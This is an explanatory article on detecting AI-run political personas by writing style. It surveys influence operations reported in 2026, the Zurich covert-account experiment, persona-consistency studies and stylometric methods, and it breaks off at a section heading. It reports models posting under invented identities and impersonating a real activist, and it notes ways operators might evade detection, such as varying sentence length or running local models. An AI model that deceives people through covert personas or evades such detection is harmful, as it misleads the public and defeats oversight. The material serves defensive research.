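# Stylometric detection of political personas run by language models

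## AI-run political personas and the ways their writing might expose them

A language model, a program that produces text in reply to instructions, can write political comments in the voice of a person who does not exist. Someone who wants to sway a debate can run many accounts, each posing as a different person, without writing any of the posts. Stylometric detection is the attempt to recognise such accounts by their writing style, using tools from the study of disputed authorship.

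An influence operation is a covert, organised effort to shape public opinion through accounts or outlets that hide who runs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines it similarly, adding that the operators may hide their intentions as well as their identity. The content need not be false. Mina (2026) points out in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a planted article can make a legitimate criticism of a government while deceiving readers about who is making it. Fact-checking such an article will not expose it, which is one reason to look at authorship instead.

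A persona is an invented identity with a set political stance, tone and writing style. An operator usually describes it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The operator might describe a retired nurse from Ohio who distrusts both parties, writes in short sentences and rarely uses capital letters. Software then passes the model a post to answer, the model writes a reply that fits the description, and an account publishes it. Only the post changes from one reply to the next, so one paragraph of instructions can produce thousands of comments.

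Operators can also give a model writing samples instead of a description. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, as Mina recounts, an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. According to Anthropic, recipients of the resulting messages did not know that they were talking to an AI-assisted impersonation. The activist is a real person, but the same technique would work for an invented persona.

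One large public collection of covert model-written replies comes from a University of Zurich team. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people argue over one another's opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts. In 42.9% of the comments, the model claimed an identity in the first person, such as a lawyer, a trauma counsellor, an immigrant or a veteran. Nobody exposed the experiment by its style, and the forum's moderators learned of it when the researchers wrote to them after the study had ended.

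### Two operations from 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon". According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They mainly produced short English comments and images about electricity bills, arguing that data centres and AI applications push up demand for power and that ordinary households pay for it. They also asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices in a grid operator's capacity auction, using facts from a real regional newspaper. X accounts that OpenAI judged likely to be inauthentic then posted the comments and images beside links to genuine news stories.

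The same operators also wrote for Chinese people living abroad, using more explicit personas. They posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors in the United States, and asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to speak about failures of American policy. They also asked for short insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, but the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. They had ChatGPT edit a work report that described their plans for Facebook. They planned to create believable personas with everyday lives, post about lifestyle and current affairs to establish each account, keep backup accounts, and separate the accounts enough to keep the platform from noticing the coordination.

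OpenAI found no evidence that the operation's content spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. The company identified the cluster mostly from information that only it could see. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese while asking for English text, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and uploaded work reports that described their objectives. OpenAI could also match text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X. None of the evidence that the company published concerns writing style.

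The second case is an Iranian operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) calls it "Bogus Bylines" because the operators placed almost 100 articles in online outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators also ran a mass commenting campaign. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) describes comments in Persian and English that often appeared only minutes apart, and more than two dozen batches of hostile Persian replies to posts by Iran International, a broadcaster critical of Tehran. The comments portrayed Iran as the injured party standing up to pressure, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news* (2026). Some comments promoted the operation's own articles.

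Most of the comments got a handful of likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts, according to Iran Journal. The operators still claimed success in their internal reports by counting views of the posts they had commented on instead of views of their comments, a practice OpenAI called misleading. On the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads, OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. As an illustration of Category 2, a network OpenAI had investigated earlier posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, and none that OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

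*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites as evidence accounts that appeared to originate in Iran, prompts mainly in Persian, and VPN connections. Some of the traces were public. The biography of one invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called him an American, but X's transparency information showed that his account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Again, none of the reported evidence concerns style, and if anything the language helped the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026) that AI had given the operators prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets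 to publish, something an Iranian operation would have struggled with a few years ago.

In a Russian case that OpenAI reported in August 2026, the linguistic clue was in text that OpenAI's models had not written. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that some of the material on the operation's website looked like machine-translated text by a Slavic-language speaker. A fluent model removes that kind of clumsy English, so any stylistic evidence that remains has to be subtler.

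Stylometric detection would matter most to people who lack the evidence that OpenAI had, such as platforms, journalists and outside researchers, who see posts but not prompts. A model's maker cannot always help them, because an operator can run an open-weights model (one whose files anyone may download) on private machines, where no company keeps a record of the requests. OpenAI says that the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises running such models locally. For operations like that, the published text and the behaviour of the accounts may be the only evidence available.

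### Stylometry, and how to read a detector's results

Stylometry measures writing style using countable or learned features of text. A countable feature can be as simple as how often a writer uses "the" or "but". The method assumes that people make many small choices out of habit, and that these habits persist when the subject changes.

Authorship attribution means choosing the author of a text from a known list of candidates. An investigator collects writing by each candidate and determines whose habits the disputed text most resembles. If the true author is not on the list, a method that must pick a candidate will attribute the text to someone who did not write it.

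Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. It does not need a list of candidate authors, so the answer can be "not the same" even when the real author is unknown. Someone who had the Iranian activist's genuine Telegram posts and a suspicious message in his name would face a verification problem.

Research on stylometric detection often uses the base rate and the AUC, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that 1,000 accounts comment on an election and a language model writes for 20 of them. The base rate, or share of examined cases that are true cases, is 2%. A detector gives each account a score, with higher scores for more suspicious accounts. Its AUC is the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.95, a persona account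 would outscore a human one in 95% of pairings.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks accounts, so anyone who acts on the ranking must also choose a cut-off score. Suppose 16 of the 20 persona accounts and 49 of the 980 human accounts score above it. The false positive rate, the share of human accounts that the detector flags, is then 5%, but only 16 of the 65 flagged accounts, about one in four, are personas. If personas were rarer, the AUC and false positive rate could stay the same while almost every flagged account belonged to a real person, and this problem becomes especially acute when screening a whole platform.

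### Four meanings of "detecting the persona"

"Detecting an AI persona" can refer to any of four questions. Answering one often leaves the others open, and each requires different comparison texts.

To tell whether a person or a model wrote a comment, an investigator needs examples of both, preferably from the same forum and on the same subjects. Jaidka and Ahmed found that covert AI comments on r/ChangeMyView invoked authority more densely than human counter-arguments there, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. These are differences between two large collections, and they may not be enough to classify a single comment. Correctly identifying a comment as machine-written would not establish deception either, because honest people also use chatbots to tidy up their English. Conversely, an account can be linked to a network of AI-written posts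 even if its own text did not come from the model in question. While investigating a second Chinese cluster, OpenAI found accounts that spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to post text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified accounts that did.

**Which model wrote the text?** This is authorship attribution applied to language models. It relies on the model fingerprint, the writing habits a model shows whatever persona it is given, so it requires samples from every suspected model. The answer is hard to check for the r/ChangeMyView comments because the public archive does not record which model wrote each one. The Zurich team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed users' minds. A detector might recognise all 1,532 comments as machine-written and still name the wrong model.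 Even a correct answer has limited value, because a match with ChatGPT's habits points to a tool that the operators share with an enormous number of ordinary users.

Testing whether two accounts run on the same instructions is a verification problem, and the most important comparison is between personas on one model. An investigator needs pairs of accounts with the same instructions and pairs with different instructions but the same model. Without the second kind, a method may confuse a shared model with a shared persona. A successful method could lead from one suspicious account to a network. But one operator can write many sets of instructions, so finding that two accounts follow different instructions does not show that they have different operators. One team was behind the mothers, clerks and investors of "Data Center Bandwagon", for example. Behaviour can link accounts when style cannot.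 OpenAI tied the stolen-data accounts to the second Chinese cluster partly because accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours.

A persona account might be exposed by writing that is too uniform for a person. A 2025 proposal to catch personas by their excessive consistency takes this approach, which relies on within-account variance, or how much a style measure varies among the posts of one account. The investigator needs posts from many human accounts, similar in number, length and subject, to learn how much people ordinarily vary. Samples from the suspected model are not strictly necessary, so in principle the test could catch a persona run on a model that no outsider has seen, and which attribution therefore could not name. It could also flag a press officer who repeats agreed lines all day. A persona account might pass if a human edits some of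 its replies or several models take turns writing them. Two such accounts could each look varied enough to be a person and still share instructions that a comparison between them would reveal.

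## The proposal that excessive consistency reveals a machine

The idea of detecting personas by their uniformity comes from *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) by Lukasz Olejnik of the Department of War Studies at King's College London. Olejnik mainly wanted to know whether one person with a good home computer could run an influence operation alone, using language models both to write the replies and to check their quality, and found that this was possible. Because the personas kept to their assigned politics so reliably, Olejnik suggested that their consistency might expose them.

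### Eight personas in 180 arguments

Olejnik wrote eight personas from one template, which set an ideology, a communication style, a tone, and an instruction such as "disagree" or "curious". One persona was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Olejnik deliberately made some combinations awkward, such as a right-wing persona who was both empathetic and sarcastic. The template also banned any mention of being an AI and asked for replies of about 300 characters, or three to four sentences.

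The personas replied to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich team had run its undisclosed accounts. Each thread contained a comment that the original poster said had changed their mind. In "response mode", the model read only the opening post and answered it. In "engagement mode", it also read the winning comment and replied to that. Four small models wrote the replies: Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. Each model answered every thread as each of the eight personas in both modes, producing 11,520 replies and no refusals.

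No person rated the replies. Qwen3 30B, one of the four writers, also acted as the judge and answered ten separate questions about each reply. Three of its answers, each a mark from 1 to 5, make up the persona fidelity score, which measures how well a reply matches the persona's description:

Persona fidelity = (style + tone + stance) / 3

The ideology adherence score concentrates on politics:

Ideology adherence = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

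Here "adherence" rates how well the content fits the assigned ideology from 1 to 5, and "intensity" rates how strongly the reply expresses it on the same scale. The "marker" is 1 if the reply contains typical cues, such as nationalist themes for a far-right persona, and 0 otherwise. The score therefore ranges from 0.9 to 4.6. For the four far-left and far-right personas, Olejnik also counted a reply as extreme if it contained a marker and had an intensity of at least 4.

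Median fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, depending on the model. For the averages below, the judge could see the thread as well as the reply.

| Model | Fidelity: response | Fidelity: engagement | Adherence: response | Adherence: engagement | Extreme: response | Extreme: engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 4.09 | 4.20 | 3.47 | 3.95 | 49% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.22 | 4.23 | 3.75 | 4.05 | 64% | 85% |
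| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 3.45 | 3.88 | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.94 | 4.10 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 42% | 69% |

The four models scored similarly on these traits and differed more in the length and vocabulary of their replies. A counter-argument made every model's replies more partisan, and far more of the replies were extreme.

Olejnik measured steadiness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For ideology adherence, the median across the eight personas was about 0.058, so a typical persona's scores varied from their average by roughly 6%. The coefficient ranged from 0.035 for the steadiest persona to 0.228 for the least steady, which was far right, empathetic and analytical.

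Olejnik concluded from this that accounts keeping the same stance and rhetoric in varied settings, "with persistently low within-persona variance, warrant scrutiny", and that platforms should track how an account behaves across conversations instead of looking for odd wording in single posts.

### Does the claim follow from the scores?

The study cannot show that the personas' consistency is excessive, because it includes no human accounts for comparison. Every thread contained a comment by a real person, but Olejnik used these comments only as prompts and never had the judge score them. The figure of 0.058 might be far below what committed human partisans would score on the same scale, or about the same.

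The small effect of context on fidelity, which Olejnik offers as evidence of consistency, cannot show whether a persona writes the same way in different settings. The judge scored the same reply twice, once by itself and once with the thread in view, so the difference reflects the judge's opinion and not a change in the writing. The effect averaged −0.12 in response mode and almost zero in engagement mode, but these averages combine large changes in opposite directions. Context lowered the score of the right-wing, empathetic, sarcastic persona by 0.59 in response mode and raised that of the moderate, empathetic, motivational one by 0.47 in engagement mode.

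The personas changed when they did face different settings. Average adherence rose from 3.51 in response mode to 3.95 in engagement mode, and the share of extreme replies rose by more than twenty percentage points for every model. An account that became more strident whenever somebody argued with it would resemble many people on Reddit and would not look especially uniform.

Qwen both wrote replies and judged them, so it might have favoured its own. There is little sign of that, since its replies got the lowest fidelity marks in both modes. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem, because each prompt named the expected trait, for instance that the text "should exhibit far right political perspective", and then asked how well the text did. In one example that Olejnik prints, from a thread on whether the chicken or the egg came first, the far-right persona replies with sarcasm and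 a jibe about "liberal mental gymnastics". The judge gives full marks for style, tone and politics, partly because it treats contempt as a far-right trait. A judge that infers one quality from another, and is told the expected answer, could give similar scores to fairly varied replies. Olejnik repeated the judging with the randomness turned off and got nearly identical scores, but that shows only that the judge's scoring is repeatable.

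The scales also have a ceiling. In engagement mode, the far-right, aggressive, sarcastic persona averaged between 4.5 and 4.6 on a scale that stops at 4.6, which leaves almost no room for variation. These scores show that nearly every reply was recognisably far right, but they don't measure whether the sentences, arguments or vocabulary stayed the same. The coefficient of variation also depends on where a scale begins. If the adherence scale were shifted to start at 0 instead of 0.9, the coefficient would rise from 0.058 to roughly 0.076, even though the spread of scores would be the same.

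The 0.058 is also puzzling. Olejnik says that it covers all 1,440 individual replies for each persona, but it seems too low for that. If a persona scored exactly 3.51 on every reply in response mode and exactly 3.95 on every reply in engagement mode, its standard deviation would be half the gap between the modes, or 0.22. Dividing by the mean of 3.73 gives 0.059, so the change of mode alone would account for all the variation in the reported median. Real replies must vary more than this, because the judge gives whole marks and one mark of adherence moves the total by 0.6.

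This does not prove an error. Personas responded to counter-arguments by different amounts, and one near the ceiling in both modes could show very little spread even among single replies. Still, 0.058 looks more like the spread among the averages for each model and mode than the spread among single replies. The distinction matters because someone watching an account sees single replies, and chance differences in an average of 180 replies are only about a thirteenth as large as those in a single reply.

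That person also sees a history, which the experiment lacked. Every output was a one-off reply to a thread, so the data don't support Olejnik's statement that the personas stay consistent "over time". An outsider also cannot score fidelity without the persona's description, which only the operator has.

### The comparison that would test it

A proper test would measure within-account variance on features that anyone can compute from public posts, such as sentence length or the rate of function words (common grammatical words such as "the" and "but"). For an account with n posts, take the value of the feature in each post, x, and the account's average, m. The variance is then

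s² = Σ(x − m)² / (n − 1)

Researchers would calculate this for persona accounts and for human accounts, and ask how often the persona accounts have the lower figure.

The human accounts would have to match the persona accounts in platform, topics and number of posts. Platform matters because conventions differ, and someone writing 300-character replies has less room to vary than a blogger. Topic matters because a person who discusses football, recipes and divorce will change vocabulary and tone more than one who discusses only tax. The number of posts affects how reliable the estimate of variance is. If a feature follows a bell curve, a variance calculated from 10 posts has a standard error of about 47% of its true value, and one from 200 posts about 10%. Among accounts with few posts, many ordinary people will look uniform by chance.

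Even then, a committed single-issue campaigner is hard to distinguish from a persona. A woman who lives next to a planned data centre, for example, might spend her evenings replying to posts about electricity bills, always with the same opinion, the same few figures and much the same level of anger. She might well score near the maximum on Olejnik's scales each time. She would look mechanical compared with a random sample of Reddit users, and she posts in the same threads where an operation like "Data Center Bandwagon" would put its personas. If a detector can tell personas from average users but not from her, it is detecting single-mindedness rather than machine authorship.

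The form of her posts may vary more than her opinions do. She might type four words on her phone at lunch and four paragraphs at midnight, and make more mistakes when she is tired. Consistent form could therefore help reveal a machine, even though consistent politics is useless as a clue. This would work only if personas' posts stay uniform in form while those of people with similar interests vary.

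### How steady personas are

Olejnik cites earlier work that suggests the opposite. Kovač and colleagues used a 40-item questionnaire to measure how consistently language models express values across short synthetic conversations. Most models were less stable than people, particularly when they played characters.

Political personas also seem to be among the harder ones to maintain. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested five models with personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The models filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered open questions, repeating each task five times. GPT-4o labelled the open-ended answers, and the study measured the spread of the labels by normalised entropy, where 0 means the same label every time and 1 means an even split. Political personas averaged 0.41 on Qwen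 2.5 32B and 0.40 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.18 and 0.07 respectively for happy or sad personas. With two possible labels, 0.40 corresponds to roughly a 92-to-8 split, but the political averages combined tasks where the answers were very consistent with tasks where they varied widely.

The unsteady tasks were mostly open questions. A model playing an economically right-wing, socially authoritarian person usually answered a question about its taste in music without mentioning politics. Reusens and colleagues counted such neutral answers as inconsistent, so part of the entropy comes from nonpolitical answers rather than changes of ideology. The personas were much steadier in surveys, essays and social media posts, which fits Olejnik's results for short replies in debates. But if an operator follows the "Data Center Bandwagon" team's plan and fills an account with everyday posts before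 turning to politics, the account will have long stretches in which the assigned ideology hardly shows.

Language models keep to a persona less well as a conversation gets longer. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, for more than 100 rounds of dialogue. The characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined, and the answers came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they interviewed the character. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the decline was not caused by running out of memory.

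Drift can begin much sooner than that. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds. They suspected that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Drift also depends on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved only slightly away from their default assistant character in coding and writing, but strongly in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They were drifting from a default character rather than an invented one, but the result suggests that an account's subject matter can affect how well its character holds.

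Argument may also unsettle personas. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Baltaji and colleagues found that instructions to debate made personas less stable when several models talked to one another. Olejnik, however, found that a counter-argument strengthened ideological adherence. The two results are compatible because Olejnik's personas answered only one comment, while Baltaji's kept talking and had time to influence each other.

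An operator can avoid most of this drift by starting a new conversation for every reply, giving the model only the same instructions and the new post. Accounts run this way should be the most consistent, and Olejnik's experiment is fairly close to this setup. If the software feeds the model a long thread each time, the account will vary more and look more human by this test. It will also drift towards the model's default voice, which might make it easier to recognise by other means.

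### How much people vary

Claims that human writing varies more than machine writing are common. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) reports this for large collections of text. But a collection of human texts has many authors, and much of its variety comes from the differences between them. The collection would still be varied if each author wrote in a perfectly fixed style.

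*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gives a better idea of natural variation. The researchers took British texts of many kinds, from fiction to academic prose, gave a model the first 500 words of each, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then compared the continuation with what the human author had written next, using six dimensions developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. Each dimension combines features that tend to occur together. One runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing.

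The researchers also compared the two parts of each human text to see how much a writer's style changes without any machine involved. The later parts were noticeably more informational, scoring 1.5 points lower on average on the conversational-to-informational dimension. People's style therefore varies even within one piece of writing.

The models could adapt to different kinds of text, though unevenly. Most of the 16 models shifted their continuations towards informational writing and explicit reference. The base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, stayed about as close to the originals as the two human-written parts were to each other. The assistant version failed on some texts, producing continuations with nearly identical scores. Uniformity therefore depends on both the model and the text it has to imitate. The shift away from the originals was much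 larger in Czech, which may matter for operations in languages with less training data than English. However, Milička and colleagues measured the average shift across texts by many authors, so a model could match that average while varying too little from one post to the next.

In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) followed 412 individual authors, including 195 Reddit users, through writing that spanned at least five years. They had models write a counterpart to each document on the same topic and at the same length. They averaged each author's texts by year and tracked 20 features, including sentence length, emotional tone and estimates of personality.

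Human authors usually changed more from year to year in meaning and emotional tone, but the models drifted further in word choice than their human counterparts in most pairs. A classifier given only how irregularly the 20 features changed separated people from models with 94% accuracy and an AUC of 0.98. This strongly supports some version of the consistency idea, although always answering "machine" would have scored 75% because three quarters of the examples were machine-written. The classifier correctly identified 81% of the human authors and mistook the rest for machines. In a separate test on the Reddit users, it misclassified about one in nine as a machine. Its most useful single feature was how irregularly sentence length changed, which an operator could try to disguise by asking for sentences of a different length each time.

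The main measure in that study also differs quite a bit from within-account variance. It captures how uneven the yearly changes are, so a writer whose sentences grew by exactly two words every year would count as perfectly regular despite changing a great deal. Cao and colleagues also tried two measures of the size of the changes. The AUC stayed at about 0.96 to 0.97, but the share of human authors recognised fell to around three quarters. Giving models summaries of their earlier writing did not close the gap, but the prompt told them to stay stylistically consistent with those summaries, so it was unlikely to encourage variety. None of the models played a political persona, and the Reddit users contributed only about two posts a year each.

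The nearest comparisons come from Moltbook, a copy of Reddit launched in January 2026 where AI agents write the posts. Each agent's owner can write a file that sets its identity, interests and manner, much as an operator would describe a persona. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared posts from five Moltbook communities with posts from Reddit communities on the same subjects over the same two weeks. Individual agents were easier to tell apart than individual Reddit users, mainly because some agents had unusual styles and posted very often. This is only indirect evidence about consistency, since an agent can differ from the others and still vary a good deal from one post to the next.

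Other work on Moltbook found that agents wrote inconsistently. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) compared each author's posts with one another and found them too dissimilar to show a consistent topic or style. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that the meaning of an agent's posts shifted almost six times as much over time as that of posts by a user of PTT, a Taiwanese forum. This gap may be partly an artefact, because differences between agents were also nearly six times as large as differences between PTT users. Both ratios could arise if the measure inflated differences more on one platform than on the other. Both studies also measure mainly what posts are about, and an account can change subjects while keeping the same sentence structure.

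Moltbook is an imperfect stand-in for covert accounts. Its agents did not need to pass as human, many were not committed to a political line, and Goyal and colleagues could not tell which ones acted alone and which posted text supplied by their owners. The average agent also posted far more than the average Reddit user.

No published study appears to have compared the within-account variance of political personas with that of human accounts matched for platform, topics and number of posts. The Zurich team's comments would allow a first attempt, since they average about 46 per account and human regulars argued about the same subjects in the same forum. But the team used its accounts to try to change minds on whatever subject came up, so they would be a poor guide to a persona that pushes one cause. Testing such a persona would require a human comparison group of people like the data-centre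 campaigner, chosen because they keep returning to one issue.

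## How stylometry measures a style and compares texts

To compare a persona with people like the data-centre campaigner, an investigator needs measurements that anyone can make from public posts. The investigator usually starts by cleaning the text and counting features in it, then puts the counts into a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. The investigator then compares vectors and uses a rule to turn the comparison into a decision.

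Cleaning the text matters because posts often contain words that the account's owner did not write. In *Authorship Attribution*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013) removed headers, signatures, greetings with names and quotations from earlier messages before trying to tell Koppel's emails from Schler's. On Reddit, an investigator would at least have to remove passages quoted from the post being answered. Otherwise two strangers who quoted the same post would seem to share its phrasing.

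Longer texts tend to contain more of any given feature, so investigators usually convert counts into rates. For example, twelve uses of "but" in 2,000 words is a rate of 6 per thousand words.

### What the features capture

The rates of function words reflect how someone builds sentences. A writer who keeps qualifying statements often uses "but" and "although", and one who strings nouns together often uses "of" and "the". Few people monitor these words as they write, and almost every text contains them. Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. Using the rates of 60 function words, the researchers correctly identified which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time.

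Character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters. The word "voting" contains four runs of three: "vot", "oti", "tin" and "ing". Counts of thousands of these runs reflect spelling ("organise" or "organize"), favourite word endings, contractions and emoticons, without anyone having to list these habits in advance. They also reflect subject matter, since "vot" is common in threads about elections.

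Punctuation shows how a writer divides sentences and marks emphasis, for instance with dashes, strings of exclamation marks or no full stops. Wang cites a study of forty British newspaper columnists in which adding punctuation to a profile of common words raised accuracy from 45% to 61%. But some of the punctuation in a published text may come from an editor or a phone's autocorrect.

An investigator can study grammar more directly by using software to label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, then counting sequences of labels. A high rate of adjective-noun pairs suggests a descriptive style, whatever the adjectives and nouns are. The software makes more mistakes on informal writing, which includes most political comments.

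Vocabulary richness measures how varied a writer's word choice is. The simplest version divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. This ratio falls as texts get longer, because a 50-word comment may hardly repeat a word, while a novel repeats most of its words many times. Some indices try to correct for this, but according to Wang they still depend on length, and richness alone is a poor way to identify an author.

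Koppel and colleagues compared several of these families on twenty prolific bloggers whose posts averaged about 250 words. The task was to name the author of a single post, and random guessing would be right 5% of the time. With a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns how to weight each feature, accuracy was 63% for function words, 61% for grammatical labels and 72% for both together. A thousand three-character runs gave 81%, and adding a thousand content words raised this to 86%. Large sets of simple features beat small sets of sophisticated ones here, though part of the advantage may come from bloggers returning to their favourite subjects.

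### Burrows's Delta

In 2001 the literary scholar John Burrows presented Delta, a measure for determining whose writing a text resembles. It combines differences in the rates of many common words into a single number. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* reports that he demonstrated it using the 150 most frequent words in verse by twenty-five poets of the English Restoration.

The first step is to put all the words on one scale. If f is a word's rate in a text, μ its mean rate across the whole collection and σ its standard deviation there, the z-score is

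z = (f − μ) / σ

A z-score of +1 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more than average. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text X and those of a candidate A, over n words:

Δ(X, A) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(X) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match. Here is an invented example with three function words and two candidates, Anna and Ben. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

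| | "the" | "of" | "but" | Delta from disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the collection | 50 | 25 | 6 | |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 2 | |
| Disputed text | 44 (−0.6) | 24 (−0.2) | 9 (+1.5) | |
| Anna | 54 (+0.4) | 27 (+0.4) | 8 (+1.0) | 0.70 |
| Ben | 46 (−0.4) | 25 (0.0) | 4 (−1.0) | 0.97 |

For Anna, the differences are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.70. For Ben they are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.5, which average 0.97, so Anna is the closer match. Ben would have been closer on the raw rates, where his differences add up to 8 per thousand and Anna's to 14. But a gap of 10 is unremarkable for a word as common as "the", while a gap of 5 is large for "but".

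Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (2006), point out that the mean cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another. What remains is the difference in rates divided by the standard deviation:

Δ(X, A) = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ(X) − fᵢ(A)| / σᵢ

The collection therefore affects the result only by setting how much each difference counts. Standard deviations from Restoration verse would give the wrong weights for Reddit comments, and Stein and Argamon advise using Delta only on documents of one well-defined type. They also note that the measure treats each word as independent of the others. Words are not independent, since writers who use long noun phrases tend to use both "the" and "of" more often.

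Later variants compare the direction of the z-score vectors instead of the distance between them. They use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when both point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, the cosine is 0.63 for Anna and −0.72 for Ben, which separates them much more clearly than distance does. Wang reports that in tests on novels in three languages, ignoring the length of the vectors was the decisive improvement. Authors seem to differ more in which words they overuse and underuse than in how strongly they do so.

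### From the best match to a yes or no

Anna's Delta is lower, but it may be that neither candidate wrote the text. Verification requires a threshold, a distance below which the investigator will accept that two texts have the same author. Investigators usually set it by measuring the distance between pairs of texts whose authorship is known and choosing the value that best separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

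A distance threshold suits only the kind of text used to set it. A word that a person uses 6 times per thousand words will usually be absent from a 50-word comment, but if it appears once, its measured rate is 20 per thousand. Two comments by one person can therefore be much further apart than two of that person's essays. Texts may also be close because they come from the same forum and cover the same subject, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for how close other people's texts on that subject would be.

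In *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, Koppel and Winter compare two texts, X and Y, with texts by other people, called impostors. They test whether X and Y are closer to each other than to the impostors, and whether this remains true when the features used for the comparison change.

Seidman (2013), in *Authorship Verification Using the Impostors Method*, gives the procedure in full. In each round, a program picks a random share of the features and a random group of impostors. X and Y win the round if, for every impostor I,

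Sim(X, Y) × Sim(Y, X) > Sim(X, I) × Sim(Y, I)

where Sim is a measure of similarity that uses only the chosen features. After many rounds, the score is the share that the pair has won, and a score above the threshold means "same author".

The random subsets protect against coincidence. Suppose X and Y both mention kilowatts constantly but have little else in common. They will win rounds that include features from the word "kilowatt" and tend to lose the others. Two texts by one author should share many small habits, so leaving out any particular group of features should matter less.

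Koppel and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pairs of blog posts, X and Y, each post cut to 500 words. Half of the pairs were by one author and half by two. For each pair, they found the 250 posts most similar to Y, drew 25 of them at random as impostors, and ran 100 rounds. In this version, Y won a round if it was closer to X than any impostor was, and the pair was classified as "same author" if Y won at least 11 rounds. If Y were no more like X than the impostors were, it would win only about four of the 100 rounds. The method classified 87.3% of the pairs correctly.

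Seidman's version for English used 25 rounds, each with 100 impostors and 40% of the features, and required the pair to win more than 70% of the rounds. Seidman's method came first in the 2013 competition run by PAN, a series of shared tests for authorship software, getting 75.3% of cases right across English, Greek and Spanish. The gap between thresholds of 11% and 70% shows how much the right value depends on the set-up.

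The choice of impostors matters just as much. If X and Y are comments on electricity prices and the impostor texts are about cooking, X will be closer to Y than to the impostors in nearly every round, whoever wrote them. Influence operations can cause the opposite error. An investigator who takes impostors from the same threads might unknowingly include other accounts run by the same operator. X could then be closer to one of those accounts than to Y, and the test could miss a true match.

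### Unmasking

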